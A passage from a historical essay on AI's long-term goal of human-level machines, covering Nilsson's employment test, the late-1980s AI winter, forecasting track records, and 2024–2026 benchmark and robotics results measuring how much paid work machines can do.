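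Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida objected that more production would use up minerals and pollute air and water faster, unless AI also got more out of each unit of raw material. He asked whether the world's most pressing need was really "more goods with less toil". Nilsson agreed that depletion and pollution were as serious as the problems he had raised, and said he had not been writing about the world's most pressing needs. He could have added that better machines let a society make the same quantity of goods in fewer hours. Dungan's objection applies if people choose more goods instead, as they largely had until then.

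David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that more people had jobs after fifty years of automation than in the 1930s, though many of the workers machines displaced had suffered. This is good evidence about machines that do particular tasks, because displaced workers could move to tasks that still needed a person. A machine that can do nearly everything people can would take those new jobs too, so the evidence is much weaker in that case.

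Drager also asked how often factory workers had been allowed to vote on automation. Nilsson replied that workers would reject it if the only alternative to a dull job was no job and no income, and that such a vote would be rigged. He said they needed another choice, in which the factory automates and the extra output pays them an income that doesn't depend on work. Joop Schopman of the University of Utrecht had already argued that the owners of automated factories would move to countries with lower taxes, so no country could provide such an income alone. Schopman didn't believe that machines would match people in everything, but he expected ordinary gains in efficiency to cause mass unemployment anyway. Nilsson answered only that Schopman had offered no solutions of his own, and didn't settle who would collect the money.

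Most of these objections are about who owns the machines and how people use them, which researchers don't decide. But a researcher who expects the owners to keep the gains still has a reason to hesitate before building the machines. Nilsson never dropped the subject, and decades later he named employment as his main concern about AI in *The Future of Work*, an essay subtitled "This Time Is Different".

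### The winter and its causes

The AI boom ended in the late 1980s. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that this was the real AI winter and that it followed a bubble governments had helped to fund. It also argues that the winter many histories place in the 1970s never happened, because the research community was growing steadily then. Shakey's loss of funding is compatible with that, since one project can lose its money while the field grows.

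Much of Drew McDermott's worst case came true. Strategic Computing did not deliver its vehicles, the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without transforming the computer industry, many AI companies failed, and researchers renamed their work. But funding never stopped completely. Ohlander came closest, forecasting a shakeout with continuing government support, although DARPA cut its AI spending more than he expected. John McDermott was too optimistic about customers, many of whom turned away.

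Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, became AAAI's president in 1993. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalled that the field had not met various expectations of the boom years and that people still feared a winter. The society responded by restating its aims. For *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (Grosz and Davis, 1994), it asked its fellows and officers for research areas that promised large scientific gains and military applications within ten years. Grosz and Davis defined AI as both the study of intelligence and the building of useful systems. They proposed simulations, information specialists, project coaches and teams of robots, but no humanlike machine. Learning, which Samuel and Schank had wanted at the centre, came first in the list of research areas. But Brachman, Dean and colleagues, a working group on the field's future that included Grosz,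 still traced AI's aims to the ancient dream of making "beings like ourselves".

Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, explains the cycle of boom and bust through statements about what AI would one day become. In the late 1980s, however, short-term commercial promises caused most of the damage, because the failures were mostly products and programmes with deadlines. Customers stopped buying Lisp machines because cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software, and they gave up expert systems that were too narrow or too expensive to maintain. They had not expected these products to become the computer friend Bledsoe imagined.

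The long-term goal did help to sell expert systems. Schank told the Austin audience about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. The developer believed that an expert system contained everything a person knew and behaved "just like a person". Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, and the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. The planners of the Fifth Generation project made a similar mistake with much more money when they set a ten-year deadline for a goal with no known completion date.

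## Nilsson's employment test and what machines can do in 2026

The Fifth Generation planners had a deadline but no good way to measure how close they were to the goal. Nilsson proposed a measure in his 2005 *AI Magazine* essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, arguing that human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay.

### From conversation to paid work

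The usual standard at the time was the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its common form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. The test covers only conversation, and the result is either pass or fail, so researchers whose program fails learn little about how close it came.

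Nilsson wanted to replace it with an "employment test", which gives a score:

score = jobs on the list that machines can do acceptably ÷ all jobs on the list

Nilsson drew his list from America's Job Bank, an official job-listing service. The list had more than 1,500 jobs, according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). He printed a sample of 22, including geographer, dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor.

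Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. People do all of them, so his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, later reprinted the reply.

Nilsson proposed testing whether machines could do a job, whether or not anyone had automated it, because many of today's jobs will disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, as making buggy whips did, and employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, ranked this as the hardest of four possible tests and the Turing test as the easiest. That ordering has held up so far. Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character,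 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations, but nobody has reported a similar result for Nilsson's list.

Nilsson argued for building a single general-purpose system, rather than raising the score one job at a time. The system would start with "minimal, although extensive" built-in abilities, and people could teach it to do any of thousands of jobs. With separate programs, engineers need a new one for each of 1,500 jobs and have to revise it whenever the job changes, whereas a teachable system can learn a new job much as a new employee does. But the score doesn't measure whether a system can be taught, so 1,500 unrelated programs that each did one job would also get 100 per cent.

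Nilsson's goal resembles Bledsoe's, with paid work in place of friendship and Ping-Pong. The resemblance is stronger in *Routes to the Summit*, an abstract for a talk Nilsson gave some fifty years after the field began. The abstract doesn't mention Bledsoe, but it compares human-level AI to an unclimbed peak, and Nilsson wrote in it that most expeditions "begin with and are sustained by dreams".

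### One machine, four scores

The formula's result depends heavily on what we count. The example below uses ten of Nilsson's 22 occupations and a hypothetical machine that can do any work people do at a desk but has no body. The worker numbers are rounded from US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates for 2023, and the task shares are invented.

| Occupation | US workers | Tasks the machine can do |
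|---|---|---|
| Geographer | 1,500 | 100% |
| Proofreader | 5,000 | 100% |
| Computer programmer | 120,000 | 100% |
| Paralegal | 350,000 | 100% |
| Receptionist | 1,000,000 | 70% |
| Retail salesperson | 3,700,000 | 40% |
| Security guard | 1,200,000 | 40% |
| Home health aide (with personal care aides) | 3,700,000 | 20% |
| Maid and housekeeping cleaner | 800,000 | 0% |
| Dishwasher | 450,000 | 0% |

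The machine can do four of the ten jobs completely, so it scores 40 per cent by job title. But those four jobs employ only about 480,000 of the 11.3 million workers in the table, so it scores 4 per cent by number of workers. If we give partial credit by averaging the last column, it scores 57 per cent. Weighting that average by the number of workers in each job lowers it to 34 per cent.

Nilsson's wording suggests counting job titles, which gives geographers the same weight as home health aides, although there are about 2,500 times as many aides. Counting whole jobs also misses partial automation. A machine that could do 90 per cent of the tasks in every job on the list would score zero, yet employers might need far fewer people. For most purposes the version weighted by workers and tasks is the most informative, but someone must divide every job into tasks and decide what "acceptably" means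 for each.

MIRI suggested giving machines the vocational exams that people take, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes two pilot studies of a similar approach, using 13 tasks from licensing and certification tests in six occupations. Experts judged whether AI could do each task, which takes fewer resources than building and testing a system but is less reliable. Another weakness is that the exams are designed for people who already have common sense, so examiners don't check that a driver can recognise a mattress on the road.

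### Others who kept the goal

By the time Nilsson gave his 2008 lecture, AI methods were in use in genomics, geology and business, but he observed that little work aimed at human-level AI. In the mountain analogy, many climbers had gone into "green valleys" to use their equipment on other problems.

Some researchers objected to this. Lenat, who was still building Cyc, defended what he called the "Big AI Dream" in *The Voice of the Turtle* (2008), a light-hearted article in which he complained about the Turing test and listed ten things that had held the field back. The following year, a group of researchers met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw up a roadmap. The group thought a detailed scale for general intelligence was practically impossible at that stage, so *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted Nilsson's goal.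 It also required a system to exist continually over a long period, much like Nilsson's computer individual, and to take on new tasks without reprogramming. Its milestones followed the stages of child development.

*The Tao of Computing* (Walker, 2012), an introductory textbook, opens a chapter by quoting Bledsoe's dream.

### Bledsoe's abilities and Reddy's challenges

Bledsoe wanted help with the names of acquaintances, and this part of his daydream has come true almost literally. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best face-recognition software failed in about 0.2 per cent of searches through a database of some 12 million people. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built a system as a warning about privacy. They connected camera glasses to a public face-search website and a language model, so that the names of strangers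 appeared on a phone.

Reading, writing and conversation are now ordinary features of commercial AI models. Reddy's "translating telephone" went on sale in January 2024, when Samsung released a phone that translates live calls in languages including Japanese and English. Models can also routinely read a chapter of a first-year textbook and answer the questions at the end. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade on a college-level biology exam for school students. But Reddy wanted a system that learns from the chapter, and a model already trained on many biology books may be able to answer the questions without reading it.

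In mathematics, Bledsoe's main subject at Texas, machines have gone well past what he described. djbinder (December 2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which a machine can find by trying many cases, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI has met Reddy's challenge of making a major mathematical discovery many times over, whatever terms Bledsoe's prize committee might have chosen.

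A machine beat the world chess champion much earlier, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov and its builders collected Fredkin's $100,000. Adams and colleagues pointed out that Deep Blue could not use its skill on any other problem without extensive reprogramming. Newell and two colleagues had allowed for such an outcome in 1958, in a passage that MIRI quotes. They thought that a successful chess machine would probably get at the core of human intellect, but that there might be a trick for playing excellent chess that would teach them little about thinking.

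Reddy's accident-avoiding car shows that a capability can exist without yet having the effect people hoped for. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Google's sister company, covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. It found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo has an interest in the result, but crashes are hard to hide and the difference is large. Yet about 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, close to the figure Reddy had hoped to cut, because nearly all cars still had human drivers.

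The physical abilities on Bledsoe's list have been the slowest to develop. Nilsson's slides include a graph, credited to Bledsoe's former face-recognition collaborator Peter Hart, that plots AI's progress as a human age. AI was a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970 and a 20-year-old "hot-rod driver" in 2005. The next point, a 10-year-old human, has question marks instead of a date. The joke is that AI was growing younger, because abilities people acquire early in life, such as handling objects in an unfamiliar kitchen, had proved harder to build than a specialist's judgement.

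A machine can play Ping-Pong. D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, put an industrial arm on rails and had it play 29 people. It beat every beginner and 55 per cent of the intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones. That meets Bledsoe's standard for Ping-Pong, since he didn't ask for a champion. But he wanted the same machine to hold a conversation, and the arm could do nothing except play.

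Two results from November 2026 come closer to a general body. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind described a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Nilsson's sample jobs include hand packer and packager, so this is a direct but narrow test of one of them. At that rate, someone else would have to sort out 40 of every 1,000 parts, which a factory might not accept. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Although the body was simulated, this result matters more for Bledsoe's machine than the factory robot does, because the same model can also write, talk and prove theorems.

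That leaves two of Reddy's tasks. Robots usually learn assembly from many demonstrations in which a person steers the robot's arms, which is easier than learning by watching. Nobody has sent a set of machine tools into space to make most of a factory out of local materials.

### How much paid work machines can do

No one has run Nilsson's test, but several benchmarks measure parts of it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Specialists with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other specialists then compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting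 83 per cent for its GPT-5.4.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours each on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is out of date.

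The gap between the two results is still informative because the tests were published a month apart and used models of about the same generation. GDPval gives the model the instructions and files it needs and requires one product. The Remote Labor Index requires a finished project, which can fail because of a single corrupted file or a building that looks different in two drawings. The table of ten jobs shows the same problem, since a machine can do many of the tasks within those jobs but few of the jobs in full.

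Both benchmarks cover much less than Nilsson's test. They leave out physical work, which excludes the jobs of dishwasher and roofer's helper and most of a home health aide's day. They also leave out most of the work between tasks, such as finding out what a client really wants or noticing that last week's plan no longer makes sense.

Some of the best evidence about whole jobs comes from OpenAI, which uses its own models in its work. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of those in writing the code that serves models to users. People chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46 per cent figure may not hold for the tasks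 they kept. If Nilsson's test were scored by job titles, this work would add nothing to the score, even though the agents were doing a great deal of skilled work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that the two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were roughly tied on its Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which is useful for comparing models and tracking progress. But Fable 5.2's score of 174 can't be converted into the share of jobs it could do.

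### Whether the dates were too optimistic

By Nilsson's standard the goal is still unmet, mostly because so much paid work is manual. The popular story that AI researchers have always been overconfident about reaching it fits the 1960s better than the 1980s. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources and put the peak of the hype at 1956–1973. He concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that companies could sell. A collection of published forecasts contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three were made by extrapolating computing power until it matched estimates for the brain.

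Even some of the notorious early forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In 1960 Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, did predict that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His timeline was far too short, but he also expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face services and in handling rough surroundings, which proved to be the work hardest to automate.

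More typical opinions varied widely. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years and 42 per cent later. A majority therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early by Nilsson's standard, but not absurdly so. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years, a range so wide that the forecast is almost certain to be right. Muehlhauser warns that the forecasts he examined came from a few overlapping groups, and that people who expect quick progress may be more likely to publish a date.

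The fifty-year forecast that Robert Park's friends laughed at runs to about 2034. Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit* later reported that most researchers still pursuing human-level AI thought it might take "another fifty years or longer". For mental work, the earlier forecast now looks more accurate.

### The method that worked

The presidents were less accurate about method. Most of them expected people to supply the knowledge, as specialists' rules, logical axioms or entries in Cyc. Today's language models get most of theirs from text. A model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that assigns a probability to each possible next word. During training, a program compares the prediction with the word that follows and changes the weights slightly to make that word more likely. After training on enough text, the model will treat "the dead duck flew away" as an odd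 sentence, though nobody has written a rule that dead ducks can't fly. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

Samuel's checkers program adjusted weights in response to its own errors in the 1950s, so the idea was old. Nilsson's slides include a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text by the same general method. The 1980s lacked enough digital text and computing power to show how far the method would go. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came close to describing the result in 1961. Muehlhauser quotes his suggestion that tasks like recognising patterns and translating languages might need a computer in which no single component has a simple function that anyone can describe.

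Bledsoe listed machine learning beside large knowledge bases, analogy and common sense, as if they were separate projects. Learning from data has since supplied much of the other three. Nilsson's 2005 plan also looks fairly good, since companies now train one general system and then teach it particular kinds of work. But he didn't predict which approach would produce such a system. In his 2008 slides, he concluded "We'll have to wait and see!" after setting out six approaches, from imitating the brain to simulating evolution.

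The older methods are still in use. AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write examples and mark answers, which is another form of Feigenbaum's collecting of expertise. Mathematicians use proof checkers built on formal logic to verify what a model has produced. The computer individual is still only partly built. Most models' weights stay fixed after release, so an agent that has to remember last month's work usually keeps notes in a file.
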